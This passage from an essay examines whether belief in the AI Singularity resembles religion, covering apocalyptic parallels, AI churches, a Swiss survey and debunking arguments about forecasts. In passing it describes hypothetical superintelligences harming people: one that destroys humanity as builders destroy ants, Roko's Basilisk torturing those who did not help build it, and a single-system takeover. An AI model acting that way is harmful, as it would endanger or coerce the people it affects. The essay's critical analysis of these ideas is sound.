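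Virtual immortality means that a person's consciousness would continue after death as software. It is an open question whether the software would be the same person or somebody new with the same memories. Unlike the Christian heaven, this kind of eternal life has a practical difficulty, which Mareš points out: it lasts only while someone maintains the equipment.

### Apocalyptic AI

The most detailed comparison is *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, by the religion scholar Geraci (2010). He compares four popular science books, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil very soon and replace this world with a pure one, where the faithful would live for ever in glorified bodies. Geraci finds four themes in both the ancient and the modern works: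 a divided cosmos, a sense of alienation, a new world and purified bodies.

Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, much as the ancient writers divided the cosmos into good and evil, and they treat the body as a limit on the mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that the worst aspect of a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". This division produces the alienation. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and both authors think that living brains will never match future machines.

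The way out is uploading, which means copying the pattern of a person's mind into a computer. Uploaded people would live in robots at first and later in virtual worlds, where, Kurzweil wrote in 1999, "a virtual body will do just fine". The virtual body is the counterpart of the angelic body. The new world would eventually take in the whole cosmos. Moravec describes robots spreading through space and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought", and Kurzweil expects intelligence to saturate the universe's "dumb" matter. Both also imagine resurrecting the dead by simulating them in enough detail, because they think that a person is a pattern and that a good enough copy would be that person.

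The parallels with resurrection and the transformed cosmos are close, but the divided cosmos is a weaker match. In Revelation, evil has a will of its own and readers have to choose a side, whereas a slow brain is a physical limitation rather than an enemy. Dividing mind from body also seems closer to Plato than to the apocalyptic writers, who expected the dead to rise with bodies. A sense of alienation is weak evidence by itself, because a medical researcher could make the same complaints about forgetting and dying.

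Unlike the medical researcher, Moravec and Kurzweil combine all four themes with a claim that the outcome is fixed. Apocalyptic writers thought God had planned the end in advance. Kurzweil relies on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which extends his claim about ever faster technology to the whole of evolution. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who shares many of their views, suggested that the rise of superintelligent machines may be inherent in the laws of physics. Not everyone in this group accepts all of these ideas. Geraci notes that Kevin Warwick, who works on robots and implants, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

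### The plot of a myth

Mareš focuses more on the plot than on the doctrines, and he finds four parts in it. The first is a prophecy, the prediction of the Singularity. The second is an identity crisis, as humans lose their position as the most intelligent beings on Earth. The third is a threshold stage, in which humanity is changing into something else. The last is salvation, a new existence beyond the limits of biology.

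The idea of a threshold stage comes from the anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied rites of passage. During an initiation, a boy may spend weeks apart from his village, no longer a child and not yet a man. Turner called this state "liminal", from the Latin for threshold. Mareš thinks the Singularity puts the whole species in a similar state. He also borrows from the historian of religion Mircea Eliade, who thought that myths let people rise above everyday life towards the sacred. Eliade wrote about myths in which time keeps returning to its beginning, but the Singularity happens once and ends the old history, which makes it more like the Bible.

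This account usefully covers pessimists as well as optimists. Mareš treats "AI paradise" and "cyber-apocalypse" as opposite myths that sustain each other. Yudkowsky told the first in 1996 and now tells the second. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them, just as builders destroy the ants on a building site without hating them. The new version keeps the prophecy, the crisis and the threshold but no longer promises salvation.

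The four parts fit too many stories. A surgeon who tells a patient that she needs a new heart also makes a prediction, upsets her idea of who she is, takes her through a state between two lives and offers her a rescue. The comparison with initiation is also imperfect, because the elders who conduct an initiation have been through it themselves and know what comes next, while nobody has been through the Singularity.

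### Nirvana

At least one futurist has used "nirvana", in its everyday sense of perfect bliss, to name a future with superintelligent machines. *From Heaven to Doomsday* (Treder, 2006) sketches seven possible futures for the twenty-first century and calls the best one Nirvana, subtitled "Our greatest dreams finally realized". In this future, billions of people upload themselves into a vast computer, keeping their personalities and memories. They can take any shape, go anywhere and learn whatever they want. Their discarded bodies become fertiliser, and by 2099 only 1.5 billion people remain on a green and recovering Earth. Treder, who co-founded a nanotechnology research group, presented this as something to imagine and aim for, and said the dates were speculative.

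In Buddhism, Nirvana specifically means the extinguishing of greed, hatred and delusion. The Sanskrit word means "blowing out", as when a flame goes out. The Buddha taught that suffering pervades ordinary life, that craving causes it, and that it ends when craving ends. Someone who reaches Nirvana also escapes the cycle of death and rebirth.

Buddhism partly resembles belief in the Singularity, since both promise release from suffering. The Buddha's first sermon includes ageing, illness and death among the forms of suffering, and Kurzweil hopes to overcome all three.

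Both end states are also hard to describe, but for different reasons. Vinge called the future unknowable only because people are not intelligent enough to understand it. When a wanderer asked what happens to an enlightened person after death, the Buddha would not say that such a person exists, does not exist, does both or does neither. He compared the question to asking which direction a fire has gone when it goes out. His point was that the question doesn't fit the case, so more intelligence would not help answer it.

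Uploading and nirvana differ most over desire and the self. The Buddha counted the craving to go on existing among the causes of suffering, and uploading is an attempt to satisfy that craving. Buddhists also deny that anyone has a permanent self. They think a person is a changing stream of physical and mental events, and that clinging to the idea of a lasting self keeps people unhappy. Nirvana ends this clinging, while uploading is meant to preserve the self by copying it.

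Like Buddhists, Moravec and Kurzweil don't believe in an unchanging soul. A Buddhist might conclude that if a person is only a pattern, there is nothing to hold on to, but Moravec and Kurzweil conclude that the pattern can be saved to another machine.

Treder's Nirvana closely resembles what traditional Buddhist cosmology calls a heaven, where gods live in great pleasure for immense stretches of time. The gods still crave, so they eventually die and are reborn. A technology that removed craving would come closer to the real Nirvana. Treder imagines something a little like this in a different scenario, in which brain implants let people adjust their moods, but they use the implants to become happier and more productive.

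### The Rapture or the Millennium

Critics most often compare the Singularity to the Rapture, which Christians who expect it usually see as one event in a longer sequence. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), a bestseller by the American evangelical writer Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson, Jesus first takes believers up into the sky. Seven years of disaster follow, and then he returns to rule over a thousand years of peace on Earth, known as the Millennium, which comes from the Book of Revelation. After that, God makes a new heaven and a new Earth.

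| | Rapture | Millennium | Kurzweil's Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people end up | away from the Earth | on a peaceful Earth | on Earth, in virtual worlds and later in space |
| Who benefits | believers | those who live under Christ's rule | potentially everyone, whatever they believe |
| How it comes | in an instant | as an age of a thousand years | through decades of accelerating change |
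| Who brings it about | God | God, in some versions with human help | engineers, and later the machines |

The Millennium is the closer match on most of these points, and the last row matters especially. Christians have long disagreed about whether Christ will return before or after the Millennium. Those who say after have often thought that people could help bring it about through missions, social reform and the spread of knowledge. A singularitarian who works to make the Singularity go well has a similar attitude, while a believer in the Rapture can only be ready for it.

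Moravec's version has two stages like those in Revelation. Geraci reports that Moravec expects people to live first in a "comfortable tribalism", an Eden-like life of ease supported by machines, and then to upload themselves and live forever in cyberspace.

The Rapture is a better match for the most sudden versions of the Singularity story and for the wish to leave the body behind. It also fits the habit of expecting the event within one's own lifetime. Lindsey suggested that everything might be fulfilled within about forty years of 1948, when the state of Israel was founded. One of Treder's less happy scenarios resembles a Rapture in which superintelligent machines depart instead of people, going to outer space or a virtual world of their own and leaving humanity behind with the technology it already had.

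Neither comparison fits the pessimists who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. In the Last Judgement, God separates the good from the bad, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, a person's faith or conduct has no effect on whether they survive.

These parallels are all Christian, which Geraci attributes to where the authors grew up. He compares the West with Japan, where Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, finds sacred power, or *kami*, in trees, rocks and things people make. When Japanese factories began installing industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for the new machines and workers offered them flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has said that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. Geraci warns against reading too much into this, since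 Mori thinks everything has the Buddha-nature and doubts that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In these examples, machines already have a place in the sacred order, which doesn't depend on history coming to an end.

The contrast is good evidence that people can combine robots and religion without expecting an apocalypse, but weaker evidence for Geraci's larger claim that Jewish and Christian beliefs caused the apocalyptic Western version. He compares American books about the distant future with Japanese customs in factories, and those would probably differ even within one country. He also says that research on Japan has only begun and that scholars know almost nothing about places such as India.

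### Churches and groups

Religion involves practices as well as the kind of hopes that authors express in books. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, has argued from fieldwork among AI enthusiasts that the Singularity is itself an object of belief. Some of these enthusiasts think they have left religion behind. She told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that many people in AI debates are uncomfortable with the "things" of religion, such as prayers and icons, and treat them as relics of a less rational age. She thinks this stops them from noticing the collective and material side of their own discussions.

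Singler has also studied people who believe they have met new gods through AI systems. They often claim to have received a new revelation, but she finds that their gods follow existing types. Generative AI recombines old material, which makes the borrowing harder to spot, so a reader who knows little mythology may think the result is original.

A few people have founded actual churches. The best known is Way of the Future, founded in California in 2015 by Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars. According to Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Levandowski told the American tax authorities that the church would be devoted to the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2017 he said that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god.

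The church does not seem to have had much of a congregation. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights organisation. The sum had barely changed since 2017, which suggests the church did not take regular collections. He announced a revival in November 2023 and said that "a couple thousand people" were taking part, but that is his own figure and doesn't show how often they meet or what they do.

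The Turing Church exists mainly online. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reports that it has a chat server, a Facebook page and a newsletter, but no altar or steeple. It aims to lead humanity to the next stage of evolution and to create God through technology.

A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 had something close to a ritual, asking supporters to send "singularity messages" to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. The sample message read, "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia: Singularity2045." The group's stated aim was to make the Singularity happen by 2045 at the latest, on the theory that greater awareness would bring it sooner. The futurist Michael Anissimov and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, both well known, appeared as administrators, though this doesn't prove that either sent a message. The monthly schedule and the appeal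 to strangers resemble evangelism, but they also resemble an advertising campaign, and it is unclear how many people took part.

Other believers have attached the Singularity to a religion they already had. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are "the same thing" in his mind.

The story also has a version of hell. A member of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, imagined a future superintelligence that wants to have existed sooner and therefore tortures everyone who knew it might come but failed to help build it. The idea became known as Roko's Basilisk. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and, according to Epstein, said it had caused some readers psychological harm. Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, ranks the Basilisk above Way of the Future in size and influence as a belief community.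 That seems generous, because the many people who have heard of the Basilisk don't necessarily belong to a community that believes in it.

### What Swiss internet users believe

The groups are small, but the expectation of very powerful AI is common. In *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,078 internet users aged 14 and over in Switzerland between June and August 2025. They recruited participants from two online panels and weighted the answers to match the country's internet users. Forty-five per cent agreed that there will in future be general-purpose AI applications "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life", while 28 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent did not know.

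SRF reported this as 45 per cent believing in a future superintelligence, while the researchers called it artificial general intelligence. The statement's wording falls somewhere between the two. It described a machine superior to people in most areas of life, but not necessarily far superior, and did not mention self-improvement or a break in history.

Latzer and colleagues count this belief as a sign of transhumanism, which they regard as the source of a new techno-religion. But agreeing with the statement isn't religious in itself. It is a claim about what machines will be able to do, and a person can accept it after trying a chatbot or reading the news, without worship or hope. Of the respondents, 60 per cent thought such AI would have a negative effect on humanity, and only 17 per cent expected a positive one. Of those who believed it was coming, 59 per cent expected it within five years,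 so for many the belief was more like a worry about the near future than a doctrine about the end of time.

Far fewer people in the survey gave answers that come closer to faith. Eight per cent agreed that "convergent technologies", which combine computing with fields such as biotechnology, could solve almost all of society's problems. Fourteen per cent thought people had a moral obligation to use these technologies to improve themselves and human welfare.

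The researchers also looked for an "everyday digital religion" in how people use their favourite services, such as WhatsApp, YouTube or ChatGPT. A quarter said they begin and end their days with these services. The researchers classed this as ritualised use, though non-religious habits such as brushing one's teeth would also fit that description. More interestingly, 23 per cent felt that a higher, inexplicable power sometimes seemed to control the suggestions they received. But this share had fallen from 30 per cent in 2023, and people can feel this way about YouTube's recommendations without believing in the Singularity.

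### Religion by content and by function

Most people who expect a Singularity do not worship anything because of it. They have no binding creed, and no authority can expel them for heresy. Those who argue about it disagree over whether it will be sudden, whether it will be good and even what the word means. They also don't need to believe in a supernatural being. Cannon told Epstein that Kurzweil "would say God doesn't exist . . . yet". A superintelligence would be a machine made by people or by other machines.

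How much these absences matter depends on the definition of religion. Some scholars define religion by what people believe in. The anthropologist Edward Tylor's classic 1871 definition was "the belief in Spiritual Beings". The University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026) reports that the theologian and ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger rejects the label "techno-religion" because he thinks AI cannot offer a personal relationship with the divine. By either test, the ordinary expectation of a Singularity is not a religion. But Kirchschlaeger's test would also exclude the forms of Buddhism in which nobody needs a god to reach Nirvana, and few scholars would accept that.

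Others define religion by what it does for people. In *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion*, Latzer lists functions such as giving life meaning, holding a society together, helping people cope with uncertainty and explaining what they cannot otherwise explain. He argues that digital technology, and the transhumanist hopes attached to it, now do much of this. In a newspaper essay, *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert* (2026), he adds that techno-religion competes with Christianity's promise of eternal life by offering it through technology and in this world. He accepts that techno-religion has no official church, clergy or deity, but argues that a religion can be private and "invisible", an idea he takes from the sociologist Thomas Luckmann.

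Latzer also cites Émile Durkheim, the founder of the functional approach, but Durkheim's definition of religion supports Latzer's case less well. In 1912 Durkheim defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite their followers in a single moral community, which he called a church. Reading Kurzweil alone does not make someone part of such a community.

Geraci uses a broader definition from the historian of religions David Chidester, who describes religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By this definition, transhumanist groups are religious, even though they usually call themselves philosophical or scientific. Chidester's term "authentic fake" is also useful for describing something that is fraudulent as a religion but still serves real religious functions, such as creating a community or a sense of transcendence.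 The drawback of his definition is that it also covers animal rights debates and most superhero films, since both compare humans with other beings.

The table applies three tests to different kinds of believer. The third is close to Durkheim's.

| | Believes in a supernatural being | Finds meaning or hope against death in the belief | Shares a sacred practice with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who agreed with the Swiss survey's statement | not because of that belief | usually not | no |
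| Kurzweil | no | yes | hardly |
| A follower of Way of the Future | no, the god is a machine | probably | in principle |
| A Mormon transhumanist | yes | yes | yes |

Kurzweil is the hardest person to classify. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. Epstein says he takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day so that he won't die just before the arrival of machines that could save him. His belief shapes what he hopes for and how he lives, but he doesn't pray to the machines and has no congregation. "Quasi-religious" describes him well. Walsh also expects machines to become more intelligent than people, but he doesn't hope for salvation from them, so the term doesn't fit him.

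## Does the resemblance count against the forecast?

Cory Doctorow begins his interview with Kurzweil, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, by admitting he can't tell whether the Singularity is a technical belief or a spiritual one. It could be both. Many critics go further and treat the spiritual side as a reason to reject the technical side, but that inference needs its own argument.

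### From resemblance to falsehood

The Singularity resembles the Rapture in some ways that are common to forecasts in general, including good ones. First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) considers whether the Singularity is just a materialist version of the Rapture and compares the two point by point. Both are supposed to happen at a specific moment, and both rest on faith, at least as the Letter to the Hebrews defines it, as the substance of things hoped for and the evidence of things not seen. But astronomers also predict eclipses for a specific moment, and a forecast of next year's harvest is also about something nobody has seen.

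In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a pseudonymous believer, Singularity Utopia (2011), compares this reasoning to saying that a cheetah is fast and a car is fast, so a car is a cheetah. Singularity Utopia adds that heart transplants improve lives enormously without being miracles. An earlier blog post, "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", had also rejected the comparison with religion. The cheetah argument is sound within its limits, but refuting one argument against the Singularity doesn't show that the idea rests wholly on logic and science, as Singularity Utopia goes on to claim. The essay also suggests that science-fiction writers mock the idea because reality is outdoing their fiction. This explains the critics' opinion by their feelings, which Singularity Utopia objects to when critics do it to believers.

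Kurzweil answered the charge in his 2005 book. He admitted that the Singularity had apparent similarities to religious hopes, but said he had not been looking for a substitute faith and had begun studying technology trends to time his inventions. That may well be true, but a forecaster's motive, whether religious or commercial, can't settle whether the forecast is correct.

The forecast could be right even if it came entirely from science fiction. The physicist Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells in 1932, and a year later he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release the energy. Other critics trace the belief to science fiction, and The Economist calls the rival camps in the AI debate accidental by-products of the genre. But the belief also has a source outside fiction, since Good was a statistician and published his argument nearly thirty years before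 Vinge's paper.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked in 2013 that singularitarians are the scientific conservatives on questions of principle. Most scientists think the brain is a physical system that obeys known laws. Someone who accepts this has no obvious reason to think that a machine could never do what a brain does, and someone who says it never could may have to propose new physics. Aaronson's point doesn't support believers' much bolder claims about dates or the speed of an intelligence explosion.

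Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues instead that people who ask whether Kurzweil's picture is accurate misunderstand prophecy, which is valuable for what it reveals about how its creators see human beings. That approach works well for novels, but Kurzweil gives dates, and a student choosing a career or a government planning for unemployment has to ask whether those dates are right.

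### Would people believe it anyway?

A stronger criticism concerns how people come to hold the belief. If fear of death would make someone believe in the Singularity whether or not one was coming, that person's belief is no evidence either way, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of the temperature. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a Singularity at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If informed people were three times as likely to believe in it when it was coming as when it was not, learning that they believed would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If they would believe in either case, the odds stay at 1 to 9. The argument is therefore a reason to disregard the believers' testimony, but not to go below 10 per cent. It also doesn't affect evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, such as the price of computing,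 although they have to check it more carefully because people who want a conclusion tend to collect the evidence that favours it.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a version of this argument in "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", her chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. She drew on terror management theory, the psychological theory that people cope with knowing they will die by believing in immortality and in powerful beings who will protect them. She suggested that belief in the Singularity can serve as an improved therapy for the fear of death, with neuroscience and AI in place of revelation. In a footnote, she granted that this does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religious claims.

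The explanation fits Kurzweil, who calls death a tragedy and expects to escape it. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill him, or the Swiss internet users who thought very capable AI was coming and would be bad for humanity. A critic could suggest another motive for them, such as the wish to live at an important time. But if the critic can add a new motive whenever the last one doesn't fit, no example could count against the explanation.

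Most of Proudfoot's chapter tests Kurzweil and Moravec's view that a person is a pattern, which uploading would preserve. Suppose engineers scan Alice's brain and, after her death, run two copies, one online and one in a robot on a distant planet. If having Alice's pattern is enough to be Alice, both copies are Alice. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so the copies are one person in two places, having different experiences.

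Moravec accepts that both copies are the original person but thinks they will become different people as their memories diverge. Proudfoot replies that this only delays the contradiction, because each later person is still supposed to be Alice. She considers the idea that identity comes in degrees, so it might be half true that a copy is Alice. This removes the contradiction, but people who hope to survive as copies want it to be fully true that they survive. Upgrades cause a similar problem, because if Alice is exactly her pattern, any improvement to the pattern replaces her with somebody else.

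Kurzweil concedes that a copy made while he is still alive would not be him, yet he writes that his "personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to one's own understanding. Kurzweil also thinks no objective test can prove that a machine is conscious, but he would accept that an upload was conscious if it seemed so. Proudfoot calls this a second kind of faith, belief without justification. This charge is harsh, since people accept one another's consciousness on much the same grounds.

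In his reply to Proudfoot's chapter, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed about the parallels with religion but called her treatment of identity "analytic nitpicking". He argued that personal identity is vague in ordinary life, and that he is the same man as forty years ago because his body and personality have been continuous. An upload created decades after his death would lack that continuity, though replacing his body parts with electronics one at a time might preserve it. Although Heylighen rejected Proudfoot's method, he agreed with her that Kurzweil and Moravec have not shown how the dead could return as software.

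None of this counts against Good's intelligence explosion, which does not depend on anyone's survival. But if the debunking argument is right, wishful thinking should be strongest where the reward is greatest, and the promise of immortality is indeed the part of Kurzweil's forecast with the weakest support.

### The charge of fideism

Fideism is the view that a belief can rest on faith instead of argument. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) accuse singularitarians of fideism in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, and they expanded the charge with Paul Bello for *Singularity Hypotheses*. They begin with events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, such as the miracles of Christianity. In their account, a rationalist believes in such an event because a strong argument proves it, and an empiricist because the evidence supports it. They find neither kind of support for the Singularity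 and conclude that its believers are fideists, but they don't conclude that it won't happen.

They mainly criticise Chalmers's argument. They hold that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and they attack his first premise, that there will be human-level AI. Human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer, for example by working like an idealised machine that can complete infinitely many steps. If so, no ordinary computer program could match human minds. Nobody can rule this out with complete certainty, so the premise isn't certain.

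Michael Anissimov, one of two futurists whose replies follow the chapter, answered that cognitive scientists had found no sign in decades of research that brains compute anything a standard computer couldn't. He thought the suggestion came from an old habit of treating humans as special, which had already proved mistaken when biologists placed humans among the animals. His first point is a good reply, but his second is another argument from motives.

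In the other reply, Vinge said that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. He argued that forecasters can rarely run the decisive experiments that scientists prefer, so they have to imagine several scenarios, decide what symptoms each would produce, and watch for those symptoms. Bringsjord and his co-authors had complained that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Vinge offered a minimal answer, which was a machine that can pass the Turing test, run at a much higher speed. He also defended a little fideism, arguing that without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but many inventions would come late or never.

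A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* noticed a simpler problem. If the critics have to debunk the believers' arguments, then the believers have arguments, and people with bad arguments are mistaken rather than relying on faith. The critics could answer that some people produce arguments only to defend a faith they already have. But that claim is about individual people, and analyzing Chalmers's premises can't establish it.

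The larger difficulty is that the charge of religious faith requires certainty. Someone who thinks Chalmers's first premise is 80 per cent likely, and gives each of the two later premises 80 per cent if the earlier ones hold, should put the conclusion at about 51 per cent. That estimate falls short of proof but doesn't require a leap of faith. The charge does apply to some people, but only to those who are sure that the Singularity is coming.

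### A record of failed transformations

People have predicted the end of the world, or its perfection, for thousands of years, and they have rarely been correct. *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the case for preparing for AI as another claim of this kind. In a reply to a critic, its author summarises the pattern as the belief that a godlike creature is coming, possibly soon, and that people will have heaven on Earth if they do the right things before it arrives, but otherwise everyone will perish.

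A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace uses a record like this to estimate the chance that the next prediction will come true. If s predictions out of n have come true, the estimate is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 100 failures and no successes, it is 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent.

The weak point is the choice of which predictions to count. One commenter argued that a claim about technology belongs with other warnings of sudden change, and gave three examples that came true. In 1942 a physicist could have warned of atomic weapons. In January 2020 a doctor could have warned that a new disease might kill millions. In 1519 an Aztec ruler might have ignored reports of strangers arriving by sea because his priests were always predicting disaster, but the strangers soon destroyed his civilisation. If 10 warnings in 100 came true, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at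 about 11 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if none did.

The original poster replied that the forecast should be compared with promises of heaven or ruin, not with every large change. The commenter chose the examples because they came true, and nobody has counted the similar warnings that did not, so neither side has a fair sample.

Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but this doesn't show how dangerous the world was, because nobody would have survived to observe a correct one. People could have observed predictions of paradise or of thinking machines coming true, so their failure is more informative.

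A poor record therefore justifies a low starting estimate, which specific evidence can still raise. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and then finds evidence that is fifty times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false should move to about 34 per cent. Thorstad's attack on the growth assumptions weakens the forecast more than any list of failed prophets does, because it concerns the specific evidence that believers would need to raise that estimate.

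The resemblance to religion may also distort the forecast without making it false. The same commenter on *The AI Messiah* suspected that people make AI fit a messiah story. A sudden takeover by a single superintelligence is a familiar plot. A slower change, spread over many systems and companies, may be just as likely but gets less attention because it is harder to tell as a story.

James Hughes, the transhumanist sociologist, developed this point in "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats" (2008). He argued that expecting a total transformation can lead hopeful believers to underrate dangers and assume that history is on their side, while leading fearful ones to overrate them. Both may become fatalists or decide that their own small group will save the world. Hughes did not conclude that the threats were imaginary. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the year 2000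 computer bug because some people stored food for the collapse of civilisation, since the fault was real and programmers spent years repairing it.

### Dates within a lifetime

If the fear of death shapes these forecasts, its influence might be visible in their dates. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed this in a 2007 essay, "The Maes-Garreau Point". Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had noticed that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into machines expected this to become possible at about the time they turned seventy, and the journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar. Kelly suggested that people predict a technology they want will arrive at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetimes.

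Vinge fits the pattern well. His thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, and he died in March 2024, aged 79. Kurzweil would turn 81 in 2029, when he expects human-level AI, but he would be 97 in the year he predicts for the Singularity.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (2012). From a collection of 257 predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 80. If Kelly was right, the dates should cluster around that year. Only 12 of the 95, or 13 per cent, were within five years of it. Their institutes both took superintelligence seriously, so they had some interest in clearing forecasters of this charge, but the data were public.

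AI Impacts later tested the same collection another way. If people expected AI to arrive just before they died, each extra year of age should shorten the predicted wait by about a year. Age had almost no relation to the wait. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found a spreadsheet error in the 2012 paper, but it affected the separate finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. A date at that distance is close enough to interest an audience but too far away for the forecaster to be embarrassed soon if it is wrong. This is a reason to distrust such dates, but it has more to do with the forecasters' reputations than with their mortality. The collection is also mostly public statements, which may differ from what ordinary believers privately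 hope.

### What believers do after a failure

Many people think that believers become more devoted when a prophecy fails. The idea comes mainly from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. For the study, researchers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago. She said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful.

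No flood or saucer came. According to the book, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began calling newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs for the prophecy could not easily admit it was false, and new converts would make it feel true.

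In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'", using newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date. After it passed, Martin took back her claims, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also influenced events. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and the observers invented psychic messages. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

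His article is one historian's reading of one archive, and it does not refute cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have tested in many other ways. But it removes the best-known evidence that failure strengthens a prophetic belief. Some groups still survive a failure. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When that did not happen, many of them gave up, while others reinterpreted the date and later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. So a critic cannot assume that singularitarians will ignore failed predictions, and has to look at how they respond.

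The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, offers a recent example because it publishes its revisions. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, already thought 2028 was a better guess, and that November he was saying "around 2030". In December the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mostly because the group expected less help from AI before then. In April 2026 the group moved its estimates earlier in "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than the group had assumed.

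Frequent changes to a forecast can look like a prophet's excuses, but less so when their direction is hard to predict. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to push the date back should push it back today, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. A prophet who keeps postponing the end moves the date mainly when it is about to pass, and always later. The AI Futures Project changed its dates while the original ones were still in the future, gave reasons, and moved them in both directions. That is encouraging, but a few revisions in a year prove little, and the harder test will come if 2030 passes uneventfully.

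### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

These habits belong to people rather than to positions, so believers and sceptics can be judged by the same signs.

| Sign of a forecast | Among believers | Among sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| It names evidence that would count against it | Vinge said a levelling-off of hardware would count against his | Nordhaus listed economic changes that would point to a Singularity |
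| It changes when the evidence does | the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both ways, while Kurzweil has kept his since 2005 | Horgan admitted that ChatGPT surprised him, but kept his 2008 verdict |
| It answers arguments, not motives | Singularity Utopia blames critics' insecurity | Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions, while The Economist points to science fiction |
| It doesn't depend on what the person wants | Yudkowsky gave up his belief that superintelligence would be good, while Brin believes because the alternative is "too awful" | Walsh doubts an explosion but still expects machines to surpass people |

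Keeping the same date can be reasonable, because the evidence may not have changed much either, but believers and sceptics should both be willing to revise their views when new evidence comes, whichever side it favours. In 2011, Bringsjord and Bringsjord cited a toddler's better command of language than any machine's as evidence against the Singularity. Language models now write and converse far better than any toddler. If the gap was evidence against the Singularity, its disappearance must be some evidence for it. A sceptic can fairly reply that a toddler learns from far fewer words than a language model needs, but that is a new test, and the sceptic should say what result would change their mind.

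## Is it inevitable, and who gains from saying so?

Forecasts of the Singularity also differ in how much they leave to human decisions. Someone who says it is coming may mean that it is possible, that it is likely if nobody intervenes, or that it will come whatever people do. A pan of burning oil, for example, will probably burn the house down if nobody acts, but someone can still put a lid on it. The claim that the Singularity is inevitable is much harder to support than the claim that it is likely, because it has to hold for every decision people might make, including a decision to stop developing the technology.

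Chalmers claims only that superintelligence is likely if nothing gets in the way, and he counts a decision to stop among the possible obstacles.

### From "likely" to "unstoppable"

Kurzweil makes the boldest claim. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate by two political scientists at Georgetown University, quotes him calling the Singularity our "destiny". His law of accelerating returns is supposed to prove that it is "not just likely but inevitable", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) puts it.

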